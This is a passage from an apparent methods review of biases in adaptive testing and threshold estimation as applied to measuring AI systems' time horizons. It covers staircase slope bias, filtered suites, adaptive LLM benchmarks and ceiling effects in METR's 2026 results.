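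Kristensen and colleagues explain the bias in much the same way, and cite a 2001 paper by Kaernbach that found it even in staircases whose steps shrink during the test.

In *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) measured the bias by simulating listeners whose true curves they knew. They ran 1,000 staircases for each combination of test length, number of answer options, target level and true slope. The fitted slopes were too steep in every condition at 50 and 100 trials, and improved little beyond 200. The paper's correction formula implies the following average errors for a two-pass staircase when the true slope is 1 in the paper's units.

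| Trials | Error with two answer options | Error with four answer options |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% too steep | 32% too steep |
| 100 | 26% too steep | 17% too steep |
| 200 | 13% too steep | 9% too steep |

These figures exclude the worst cases. Some short staircases showed chance performance at one level and perfect performance at the next, so the best-fitting curve was infinitely steep. The researchers discarded these runs and simulated replacements.

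The bias was much smaller in simulations by Kristensen and colleagues, at most about 5%, because each fit combined at least 25 people with 25 trials each. Their staircases estimated the 50% threshold at least as well as a design with randomly chosen levels, but estimated the slope less accurately.

An error in the slope distorts the result when someone converts a 50% horizon into one at a higher success level. If a system's true slope is 0.6 but the estimate is 0.8, a third too steep, a correct 50% horizon of four hours gives an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 48, and a 99% horizon of four and a half minutes instead of 71 seconds. If the true slope is 0.4, the same relative error makes the 80% horizon 1.8 times too long.

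If every AI system's slope were off by the same proportion and the true slopes were equal, the growth rate would be unaffected. Switching methods partway through a series could distort it, however. If horizons double every four months, a jump from 48 to 72 minutes caused by the switch would look like more than two months of progress.

The published correction factors are easy to apply, but they depend on the curve, the step size and the length of the test, so anyone testing AI systems would have to simulate new ones. Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2013), in *Signal detection theory and vestibular perception*, address the same problem in experiments on the sense of balance by changing how the curve is fitted.

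A tester can also avoid the bias during data collection by running two new tasks at each length, using the first result to choose the next length, and fitting the slope only to the second results. This works because the second results never influence which lengths the tester tries, but it leaves half of the runs out of the slope estimate.

A tester can also mix in tasks chosen at random before the test begins. If a fifth of the tasks come from an even spread between 3 seconds and 30 hours, the tester needs about 14% more runs to locate a four-hour horizon with the same precision. The random tasks can provide an unbiased but weak check on the slope. In a test of 200 tasks, the 40 random ones would measure the slope with a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the error in the example.

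For AI systems, the remedy that needs the least extra testing is probably to use adaptive testing only for the 50% horizon and take the slope from a fixed suite that many systems have already attempted. This works only if the new system's slope is similar to theirs.

### Where a staircase settles

Kaernbach's weighted staircase finds an 80% horizon by making the step to an easier task four times as large as the step to a harder one. In a long test, the system passes exactly 80% of the tasks it is given, but their average length is shorter than the 80% horizon. This happens because the success curve bends, so that below the horizon, a step to a longer task lowers the chance of success by more than an equal step to a shorter task raises it. To keep the average success rate at 80%, the staircase has to give short tasks more often.

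This error depends on the step sizes. For a system with an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, a staircase that moves up by a quarter of a doubling and down by one doubling gives an average length of 43 minutes. If each step is four times as large, the average is 28 minutes, where the system passes 87% of tasks. More runs do not reduce the error, because the staircase has already settled. Levitt's three-pass rule is much less affected. With steps of one doubling, the average of its turning points is within 4% of the length where the system passes 79.4% of tasks.

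Smaller steps reduce the error but require more finely spaced tasks and take longer to reach the right region. A procedure can also start with large steps and shrink them. *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* reports simulations in which such staircases converged accurately whatever the spread of the curve, as long as they started with a clearly detectable stimulus and a large first step. They also outperformed fixed-step staircases.

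Fitting a curve to all the results usually works better than averaging the levels. *Psychophysics with children* compares such methods for test takers whose attention lapses. Thresholds from fitted curves were less biased than either the average of the turning points or the most probable value from QUEST, even when the fit assumed no lapses.

If the test is short, the starting point can matter more than any of this. Suppose a tester begins with easy tasks, doubles the length after each pass, and reports the length of the first task the system fails. A system with a four-hour horizon has many chances to fail before it reaches four-hour tasks. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the first failure comes at 1.4 hours if the tester starts with tasks of about a minute, and at two hours if the tester starts at 15 minutes. The tester can remove most of this bias by continuing past the first failure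 and discarding the early climb, but the discarded runs then don't contribute to the estimate.

### Expectations that pull the estimate

The prior in a Bayesian procedure, meaning the probabilities it starts with, can also bias the result. If the prior is based on the trend in earlier systems' horizons, it lowers the measured horizon of a new system that is well above that trend.

Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of two hours and the true horizon is eight. The table shows roughly what the tester would report on average if all tasks were close to the true horizon. The last two columns differ in how confident the tester was in the prediction.

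| Independent tasks | Prior standard deviation of 1 doubling | Prior standard deviation of 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 50 | 6.2 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 200 | 7.4 hours | 7.8 hours |

With 15 tasks and the more confident prior, a fourfold leap looks like little more than a doubling. This bias is serious because people use the measurement to find out whether progress is speeding up. The tester can avoid it by using the prior only to choose tasks, and not in the final fit. Leaving the prior out of the fit raises the standard error in this example from about 0.65 to 0.86 doublings.

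Priors are easier to justify for quantities that the data barely constrain. *Fitting the psychometric function* puts priors on the guess and lapse rates as well as the threshold and slope, and uses many simulated experiments to measure the resulting bias. Even a well-chosen prior for the lapse rate can change a 99% horizon considerably.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Testers sometimes stop early because a result already seems convincing. Medical researchers have studied this closely, because a drug trial that ends early when the drug seems very effective tends to exaggerate the effect. Kristensen and colleagues describe work showing that trials usually overstate the effect by a lot if they stop early and understate it slightly if they continue.

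The same pattern appears if a tester runs ten tasks, stops if the system passes at least seven, and otherwise runs ten more. Suppose the true success rate is 50%. About 17% of tests stop early, with an average success rate of 74%. The others finish with an average of 47.5%. The average across all tests is 52%, so the overall bias is small, but it rises to about 24 percentage points if someone publishes only the tests that stopped early.

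The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, but then no runs are saved by stopping early. Using only the first ten results also gives an unbiased estimate, but discards the rest. Kristensen and colleagues point out that this second remedy does not work for a staircase, because a staircase starts adapting after its first trial.

### Corrections from educational testing

Educational testers found that maximum-likelihood estimates of ability can be biased even when the test is not adaptive. The estimate tends to be too high when the questions are too easy for the test taker and too low when they are too hard. Estimates of time horizons have the same bias. If an AI system takes 15 tasks that it passes 80% of the time, its estimated horizon is about 15% too long on average. The bias vanishes at a success rate of 50%, so an adaptive test that keeps tasks near the horizon reduces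 it.

Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, derived a correction that removes the largest part of the bias without increasing the variance in long tests. For tasks of equal difficulty, it amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results:

corrected log-odds = ln((passes + 0.5) / (failures + 0.5))

If a system passes 12 of 15 one-hour tasks, the uncorrected horizon is 5 hours and the corrected one is 4.4 hours. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty, because the 95% interval extends more than a factor of four in each direction. In *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, Linacre (2009) also found that the correction works but that the original bias hardly matters for most practical purposes.

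Warm's method is more useful when a test taker gets everything right. Partchev notes in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability* that maximum likelihood then gives an infinite ability, while Warm's estimate stays finite. But a finite estimate can also be misleading. If a system passes all 15 one-hour tasks, its corrected horizon is 53 hours, which depends almost entirely on the added half-failure and the assumed slope.

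Warm also assumed that the difficulty and discrimination of each item are known exactly. Testers actually estimate them from earlier test takers, and adaptive testing increases the effect of the errors because it selects items with high estimated discrimination, some of which have high estimates only by chance. Suppose every item in a large collection has the same true discrimination, and the estimates have a typical error of 20%. The tenth of the items with the highest estimates will appear, on average, 35% more discriminating than they are. The standard error calculated for a test built from them will be about a quarter too small.

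Olea Díaz, Barrada González and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated this effect with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people having taken the items beforehand. Over wide ranges of ability, the tests overstated their precision by up to 40%. The problem was worse when the item collection was larger relative to the length of the test, because a procedure with more items to choose from selects more that, by chance, look better than they are.

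Testers of AI systems have data from far fewer earlier test takers. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis used 26 AI systems, many of them from the same few developers. Estimating each task's discrimination separately from so little data would produce large errors, so an adaptive procedure that used those estimates could easily do worse than one that treated all tasks as equally discriminating. However, treating them equally ignores real differences between good and bad tasks.

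van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, propose checking the results against separate data. A tester could, for instance, use half of the earlier AI systems to choose the tasks and the other half to estimate the difficulties and discriminations used in scoring. An item that looked good by chance in one half will usually look ordinary in the other. But with 26 systems, each half has only 13, so the standard errors of the item estimates are about 40% larger than with the full set.

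### Suites filtered by earlier results

A test suite can be adaptive even when every AI system takes the same tasks. Its designers may drop tasks that all earlier systems passed, since these no longer help tell systems apart, and tasks that none passed, since these may be broken. This saves money but changes which tasks remain at each task length.

In the earlier example, an AI system has a one-hour horizon and faces an equal mix of easy, average and hard tasks at every length. If the earlier systems were about as capable as this one, nearly all of them would pass the easy 15-minute tasks and fail the hard four-hour tasks. Without these tasks, the success rate falls from 82% to 73% at 15 minutes and rises from 18% to 27% at four hours. The fitted slope drops from 0.75 to 0.49, and the 80% horizon drops from about 16 minutes to about 8. The 50% horizon stays the same only because the example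 is symmetric.

Zhao found that filtering also distorts a measure that compares repeated runs to show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. The measure equals one when the risk is constant and exceeds one when it falls. In simulations based on METR's task suites, dropping tasks that all or no AI systems passed raised the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32. Without filtering, the average error was at most about 0.02. A filtered suite could therefore make a constant risk appear to fall.

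Selection can also arise from the number of runs, because comparing runs requires at least two per task. A tester who reruns some kinds of task more often makes those kinds more likely to be included in the analysis. In Zhao's calculations for a constant risk, the measure is 1.14 if a task's chance of inclusion equals its chance of failure, and 1.73 if it equals its chance of success. The measure stays correct if inclusion depends only on task length, or if difficulty changes the chance of inclusion by the same proportion at every length.

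Keeping only the tasks that one system failed also biases comparisons against that system. Suppose systems A and B are equally capable and both have a one-hour horizon in the example above. A tester runs A once on many one-hour tasks and keeps those it failed. A's recorded success rate on the new suite is 0%. B passes about 23% of the same tasks, because some of A's failures were bad luck. If B is the newer system, the gap looks like progress although there has been none.

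Running A again on the remaining tasks would close the gap between A and B if A's runs were independent given each task's difficulty. But an AI system's repeated runs on a task agree more often than independence would predict, so A would probably still do worse than B. Choosing the tasks with systems that will not appear in the comparison is safer, but it means leaving those systems out of the trend.

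Zhao advises against filtering tasks by their results at all. When that is too expensive, designers can keep a random tenth of the tasks they would have dropped and give each one ten times the usual weight. This restores the original mix of tasks on average, but it makes the estimate noisier because one unexpected failure on a retained easy task counts as ten.

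## What has adaptive testing achieved with language models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that an adaptive test of 30 to 100 questions can nearly reproduce a language model's result on a benchmark of thousands. Where the studies allow a fair comparison, much of the improvement comes from scoring the answers with an item response model, which also works when the questions are chosen at random. Choosing the questions adaptively helps further, sometimes only a little and sometimes as much as doubling the length of the test. None of the studies measured a time horizon, and few tested systems stronger than every system used for calibration.

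The first methods used fixed subsets of questions. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks chose about 100 questions per benchmark by grouping similar ones, and in 2025, metabench filtered for the most informative questions.

### The usual procedure

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a typical version of the adaptive method on five benchmarks:

1. Collect the answers that many existing systems gave to every question, and use them to estimate each question's difficulty, discrimination and guess rate.
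2. Start the new system at an average ability and ask it a question of matching difficulty.
3. Update the ability estimate, and pick the next question at random from the five with the most Fisher information at that ability.
4. Stop when the standard error falls below a set limit, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.
5. Predict the score on the whole benchmark from the actual answers and the estimated chance of success on every question not asked.

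The answers came from more than 3,000 language models on a public leaderboard, and the researchers held back a tenth of the models to test the method. The table gives the average error of the predicted score in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. The metabench figures are for the larger of its two published subsets.

| Benchmark | Random | tinyBenchmarks | metabench | Adaptive |
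|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 4.9 (100) | 5.0 (100) | 5.4 (133) | 4.8 (70) |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.1 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.7 (154) | 2.3 (48) |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 2.4 (100) | 1.9 (97) | 5.0 (93) | 2.0 (41) |

The adaptive tests did about as well with 41 to 70 questions as random subsets did with 100. Li and colleagues report a saving of up to 90% relative to the full benchmark, not to a random subset.

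The methods in all the columns use an item response model to predict the full score. Without one, the percentage of correct answers on 100 random questions would differ from the full score by 3 to 4 points on average for a system that scores between 50% and 80%. On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the item response model therefore reduced the error by roughly a quarter to a half, even with random questions. On WinoGrande it seems to have increased the error, and lengthening the adaptive test from 32 to 70 questions only reduced the error from 5.0 to 4.8 points.

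On two of the three benchmarks, the ability estimates were also less precise than the stopping rule implied. Ability on this scale runs from about −3 for the weakest systems to 3 for the strongest, and the tests in the table stopped at a standard error of 0.1. If that figure were right, the average error in ability would be about 0.08. It was 0.064 on TruthfulQA but about 0.16 on the other two benchmarks. Errors in the estimated difficulties and discriminations are one likely cause, since simulations of educational tests show the same underestimation of error.

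### Scoring and selection

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, measured the two gains separately. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 snapshots saved during the training of each of six others. They measured how well a short test on one benchmark predicts a snapshot's rank on another that measures the same ability. The table shows how many places the predicted rank was off on average.

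| Questions | Random, percentage correct | Random, item response scoring | Adaptive, item response scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 questions, the new scoring method improved the prediction by about six places and adaptive selection by two more. Good fixed subsets came close, with tinyBenchmarks off by 9.8 places using 100 questions and metabench off by 8.7 using 143.

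Adaptive selection mattered more for the steadiness of the results. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a system's result jumped from one snapshot to the next, relative to its overall progress in training. With 100 random questions, this measure was 19.8 under ordinary scoring and 17.8 under item response scoring. Adaptive selection lowered it to 6.1. The tinyBenchmarks subset had a value of 30.5, worse than random questions with ordinary scoring. Adaptive testing would therefore help someone watching for small improvements during training far more than someone who only wants a rough ranking.

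Some of the gain may come from avoiding bad questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong systems often "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, so its estimated discrimination is low and the procedure rarely picks it.

### Rankings and forecasts

Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to summaries, translations and other answers with scores between 0 and 1. The expected score follows the usual logistic curve, and the spread of scores around it is

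variance of a score = k × expected score × (1 − expected score)

A pass-or-fail question has a k of 1. A smaller k means less noise, so each answer reveals more about ability.

They wanted to rank language models, not predict their scores. They gathered answers from 21 models on five data sets, then repeatedly held out four models and calibrated on the other 17. With about 2% of the items, the adaptive method put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order as a full evaluation did. With the same number of items, a fixed set of the most discriminating ones ordered 86% of pairs correctly, and random items 81%. Across nine combinations of data set and scoring method, the adaptive method did best in four and the fixed set in another four. This comparison therefore gives only weak support for choosing items adaptively over using a well-chosen fixed set.

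The adaptive method can also leave two language models unranked when they are too close to separate. Of the pairs it ranked, 99% were in the correct order, but it left 51% of pairs undecided, compared with 26% for the full evaluation.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used short adaptive tests to forecast which of several mixtures of training data would produce the best language model. Developers usually train small models on each mixture and extrapolate. The data covered 25 mixtures, 6,612 training snapshots and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. The researchers calibrated the questions on five mixtures and tested the forecasts on the other 20. They used the probability that each model gave to the correct option, which contains more information than whether its answer was right or wrong.

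The adaptive procedure was allowed 50 questions on each benchmark, or about 500 of the 37,682 in all, a reduction of about 98.7%. The paper reports a reduction of 99.9%, which would mean 50 questions in total. The forecasts matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the forecasts showed no useful trend. The questions in those benchmarks had almost the same estimated difficulty and discrimination, so the procedure had little basis for choosing among them. Truong and colleagues compared their approach with conventional forecasts, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from adaptive selection.

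HellaSwag had worked well in the two earlier studies. The results may differ because Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions using only language models with up to a billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards. Questions that are about equally hard for weak systems may still distinguish between stronger ones.

### Agents and expensive tasks

Savings matter most for agents, AI systems that use tools over many steps to complete a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $163 for one run of 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and up to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general-assistant tasks. But agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to choose from, and fewer systems have attempted them. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) notes that item response theory is still rarely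 used for software agents, which have sparse results and long runs.

Johnson and Helm's *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) provides the clearest comparison. They used published results from 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. To predict a system's full score, they calibrated only on systems built on other families of language model. The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

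| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random, plain success rate | Random, item response scoring | Adaptive, item response scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 39.6 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

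With 20 tasks, item response scoring again brought the larger gain. Adaptive selection then reduced the error by about another quarter, nearly as much as doubling the number of random tasks would. The single-task results are less impressive given that guessing the average score of the other systems, without running any tasks, gives an error of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench.

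An agent's run also leaves a long record of what it did. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarise these records and compared the summaries with those of earlier systems. After one random task on SWE-bench Verified, this extra information reduced the error from 12.7 to 8.1 points. After 20 adaptively chosen tasks, it made no difference there and almost none on Terminal-Bench. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly improved ability estimates by including the length of a system's written reasoning. They used more than 80 language models and four mathematics benchmarks.

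A good initial estimate of ability can help as much as good task selection. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) split an agent's ability into the ability of its language model and that of its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. If both parts have appeared in other agents, the sum of their abilities predicts how the new combination will perform. For 30 held-out combinations on SWE-bench Verified, this prediction, made before any testing, was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. When adaptive task selection was added, the advantage lasted for a while, but the methods had converged after about 40 tasks.

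### What one company chose

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested these methods on a data-analysis agent in use at Meta, with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The researchers calibrated on 287 runs from the first four weeks and predicted the scores of 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

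| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset spread over all difficulties | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability and equal discriminations | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities and unequal discriminations | 1.97 | 1.03 |

In She and Lin's comparison, the simple adaptive test, which assumed equal discriminations, was no better than a random subset at 100 questions, while the richer one reduced the error by a third. Ge and colleagues also assumed equal discriminations, and their gain faded quickly, while Johnson and Helm let discriminations differ. Matching difficulty to ability may therefore help little by itself, as one would expect from shallow success curves, and more of the benefit may come from choosing tasks that separate systems sharply. She and Lin's comparison doesn't settle this, because their richer method also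 allowed for several abilities.

They adopted the fixed subset anyway because it was simpler to operate. It also worked for five other families of agent without new calibration. The extra error of less than a percentage point was evidently acceptable to a team that tests the same product many times a day.

Ndzomga proposes the still simpler rule of keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the remaining tasks gave nearly the same ranking of agents as the full benchmark, with rank correlations above 0.9. On Terminal-Bench, random subsets of the same size did equally well. The rule helped most on small or uneven benchmarks such as CoreBench Hard, where the correlation was 0.90 with about 14 selected tasks and 0.78 with random ones.

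Reduced benchmarks predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. In the best case, a reduced benchmark explained 90% of the variation in full scores when similar agents were available for calibration, but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. This is accurate enough for a company choosing between two agents, but not for a regulator who needs to know whether an agent has crossed a fixed threshold, because an error that shifts all scores equally can move agents across the threshold without changing their ranking.

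Other researchers save money without dropping tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting the outcome, and *PACE* (2026) discusses predicting agent results from cheaper benchmarks without tools.

### From benchmark scores to time horizons

All these studies measured success by agreement with a full benchmark or with a ranking based on one, which is an easier target than a time horizon. A system that passes half of 500 tasks scores exactly 50% on those tasks, but as an estimate for similar tasks in general, that score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A shorter test can at best reproduce the 50%, so its estimate has at least as much error. A shorter version of METR's suite would likewise save money but would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

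Ndzomga's rule would also distort a horizon, because filtering tasks by past results changes the slope of the success curve. An adaptive test avoids this if its statistical model accounts for each task's difficulty, but researchers still have to convert ability into hours. Ge and colleagues cite research that found a straight-line relationship between estimated task difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Researchers could use such a line for the conversion, though the scatter of tasks around it would add to the uncertainty.

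For long tasks, most of the work is in calibration. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 language models on every item at four settings each, equivalent to 68 full evaluations. They calculated that the adaptive method would need about 70 further evaluations to save as much work as calibration took. That many evaluations is realistic for a popular benchmark of short questions, but not for a suite of day-long tasks that a laboratory replaces every year. Ndzomga's rule needs only five to ten agents to get started, because it sorts tasks by pass rate and estimates nothing else.

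In simulation, Truong and colleagues calibrated questions with only two systems, recovering the difficulties almost perfectly, by using each system's chance of success on each question instead of a single pass or failure. But the simulated probabilities had a typical error of only 0.01. To measure a 50% chance of success that precisely, an agent would have to attempt the task 2,500 times. The simulated answers also followed the statistical model exactly, which real answers do not.

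Difficulty can also be estimated from the task itself, without first running agents on it. Ge and colleagues predicted it from the task description, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code. They then measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the rate was 84%, compared with 72% using only each agent's average success rate and 94.5% using difficulties estimated from actual results. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark left out of the calibration entirely, it was at most 70%, compared with 91% using actual results. Such predictions could help to choose the first tasks in an adaptive test, but they are too rough to replace calibration.

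### Systems stronger than the calibration set

Adaptive testing has the least support for the newest and strongest systems, which AI developers most want to test. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if every calibration system failed a question, the data can show that it is hard but not how hard, so all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger system soon reaches these questions, and the procedure then has no basis for choosing among them or for estimating how much stronger the system is. The researchers propose recalibrating regularly with new results.

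*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a test in which several methods were calibrated on the weakest 50% or 70% of a set of language models, then used to predict the results of the strongest 30% from a tenth of the questions. A plain average over random questions beat every method that relied on patterns in the weaker models' results, except augmented inverse probability weighting. That method predicts the results on the unasked questions, then corrects the total using the prediction errors on randomly sampled ones. Its advantage over the plain average was within the margin of error.

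This comparison tested only methods that use fixed subsets of questions, so it does not show how an adaptive test would have done. But adaptive tests depend on the same kind of calibration, including to choose their questions. Until someone repeats the experiment with adaptive selection, testers should not assume that savings measured on ordinary systems extend to a new system that outperforms them.

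Other tests of transfer were less demanding. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on language models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in the predicted score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and withholding one family of language models had the same effect. Many later releases are small, so most of the 322 were probably within the range of the calibration set.

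Balkır and colleagues withheld three families and ranked one language model from each. The adaptive method now had a clearer lead, ordering about 88% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the fixed set and 79% for random items. The fixed set ordered every pair correctly on five of the nine combinations but ranked the language models in nearly reverse order on two others. The adaptive method can partly recover from a poor choice of items because it chooses later items based on each system's answers. This evidence is suggestive at most, since only three language models were ranked.

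Ndzomga came closest to a realistic test for agents by predicting each new leaderboard entry from all earlier ones. On Terminal-Bench, the reduced set of tasks still ranked agents almost perfectly over three and a half months. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in capability can make the selected tasks too easy, and recommends running the full benchmark again when that happens.

The time humans need for a task gives a partial measure of its difficulty, even if no AI system has passed it. METR's scale, for example, rates a 20-hour task as harder than a 10-hour task. But the scale doesn't capture differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which calibration would.

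### Several abilities and repeated questions

A single ability score can mislead when a benchmark mixes different skills. An adaptive test may mostly select the kind of question that discriminates best and provide little information about the other skills. She and Lin's results support allowing for several abilities, but Hofmann and colleagues tried this and got worse results than with one ability per benchmark. The amount of data may explain the disagreement. She and Lin had 287 calibration runs for 519 questions, while Hofmann and colleagues had 102 language models for benchmarks with up to thousands of questions. Li and colleagues found that the statistical model behind tinyBenchmarks fitted badly, which they attributed to estimating up to 15 abilities from 395 language models.

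Testers with little data can model a single ability and require a minimum number of questions of each kind. This makes the test slightly longer, because the procedure can't always choose the most informative question. For agents, it may be the only workable choice, because a few dozen systems are too few to fit a statistical model with many abilities.

Balkır and colleagues warn that developers who can predict a test's items can train their systems on them, and suggest recalibrating and renewing the items from time to time. Li and colleagues make the selection less predictable by choosing at random among the five best questions. In their tests, no question appeared in more than 12% of sessions, and two sessions had 11% to 23% of their questions in common.

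A small suite has too few tasks to keep the overlap between agents so low. If each agent attempts 20 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, two agents will share 22% of their 20 tasks on average, even with random selection. Adaptive selection raises the overlap for agents of similar ability, because the same few tasks are the most informative for both.

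## How is a threshold estimated when an AI system passes almost every task?

If an AI system passes every task in a suite, maximum likelihood gives it an infinite time horizon, because a longer horizon always makes a perfect record more probable. A few failures make the estimate finite, but how high the true horizon could be remains very uncertain. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are original and use a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

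### A suite without hard tasks

Suppose a suite has 100 independent tasks, 20 each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and an AI system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its 80% horizon is 8 hours, well inside the suite's range. The system passes 69% of the 16-hour tasks and fails about 15 of the 100 tasks.

Fifteen failures are too few to measure the slope precisely. Its standard error is 0.24, so the results are compatible with a true slope anywhere from 0.14 to 1.06. The curves in that range all predict a success rate of about 82% on 7-hour tasks, where the suite provides the most information, but they diverge for shorter and longer tasks. The steepest curve falls to 50% at 19 hours and the shallowest at about 13,000 hours. They fall to 80% at 7.5 and 14 hours, respectively.

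The table gives 95% intervals for this suite and for three ways of improving the estimate. Each interval is the range of task lengths at which the success rate could plausibly be 50% (or 80%), given typical results.

| Test | 50% horizon (true value 40 hours) | 80% horizon (true value 8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks of up to 16 hours | 16 to 20,000 hours | 3.5 to 31 hours |
| 200 tasks of up to 16 hours | 19 to 380 hours | 4.9 to 15 hours |
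| 100 tasks of up to 16 hours and ten of 64 hours | 20 to 230 hours | 3.6 to 15 hours |
| 100 tasks of up to 16 hours, slope known to be 0.6 | 21 to 78 hours | 4.2 to 16 hours |

In the first row, the lower end of the 50% interval is 40% of the true horizon, while the upper end is about 500 times the true horizon, or roughly ten years of full-time work. Adding ten 64-hour tasks improves the 50% estimate more than adding another 100 tasks of the old lengths, although both additions have almost the same total length.

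An adaptive procedure cannot get around this limit. When a system passes a 16-hour task and the test set has nothing longer, a staircase can only run more 16-hour tasks. If the system's horizon is 40 hours, each of these gives 86% as much information about the horizon as a 40-hour task would. If the horizon is 100 times the length of the longest task, each gives only 7% as much as a task at the horizon would. Both figures assume that the slope is known, and results at a single length cannot reveal it.

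### METR's suite from January to November 2026

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as AI systems improved. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite added some in January 2026, but METR noted even then that few of the suite's tasks were beyond the latest systems.

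Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate was 2.3 times the lower end. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time. Its average success rate on the 19 tasks could therefore have been from about 21% to 74%, depending on how often it solved those ten.

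The estimate also depended heavily on a few public tasks. Without them it fell to about 7 hours, mostly because of RE-Bench. The public tasks are one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 in HCAST, the largest part of the suite, and all five in RE-Bench. METR lists the RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.5 had not already scored 100%:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
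| Code-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling laws | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

In another test, METR added random errors to the task lengths. Curves fitted by local linear regression then sometimes never fell to 50%, so they gave no 50% horizon. A logistic curve always crosses 50% somewhere, so it would give a horizon even for those data sets.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Setting the limit below the longest task lengths makes sense because fitting the curve requires some results on tasks longer than the horizon.

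Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that were more open-ended. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI systems, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The systems also usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the coding and optimisation tasks, a comparison that does not require fitting a curve.

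A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is between the 131 days METR had found on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite for systems released since 2023 and the 89 days it had found for those released since 2024.

The new level is harder to reconcile with the old one. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months to reach 27 hours in November, it would have been about 5 hours in February, when Opus 4.6 came out with a published horizon of 12 hours. If the 27-hour system dates from September, the February figure would be 7 hours. Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend, or the new tasks may be harder for their length. The 12-hour estimate was also probably too high. When METR left out the public tasks and corrected for errors in task length, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes.

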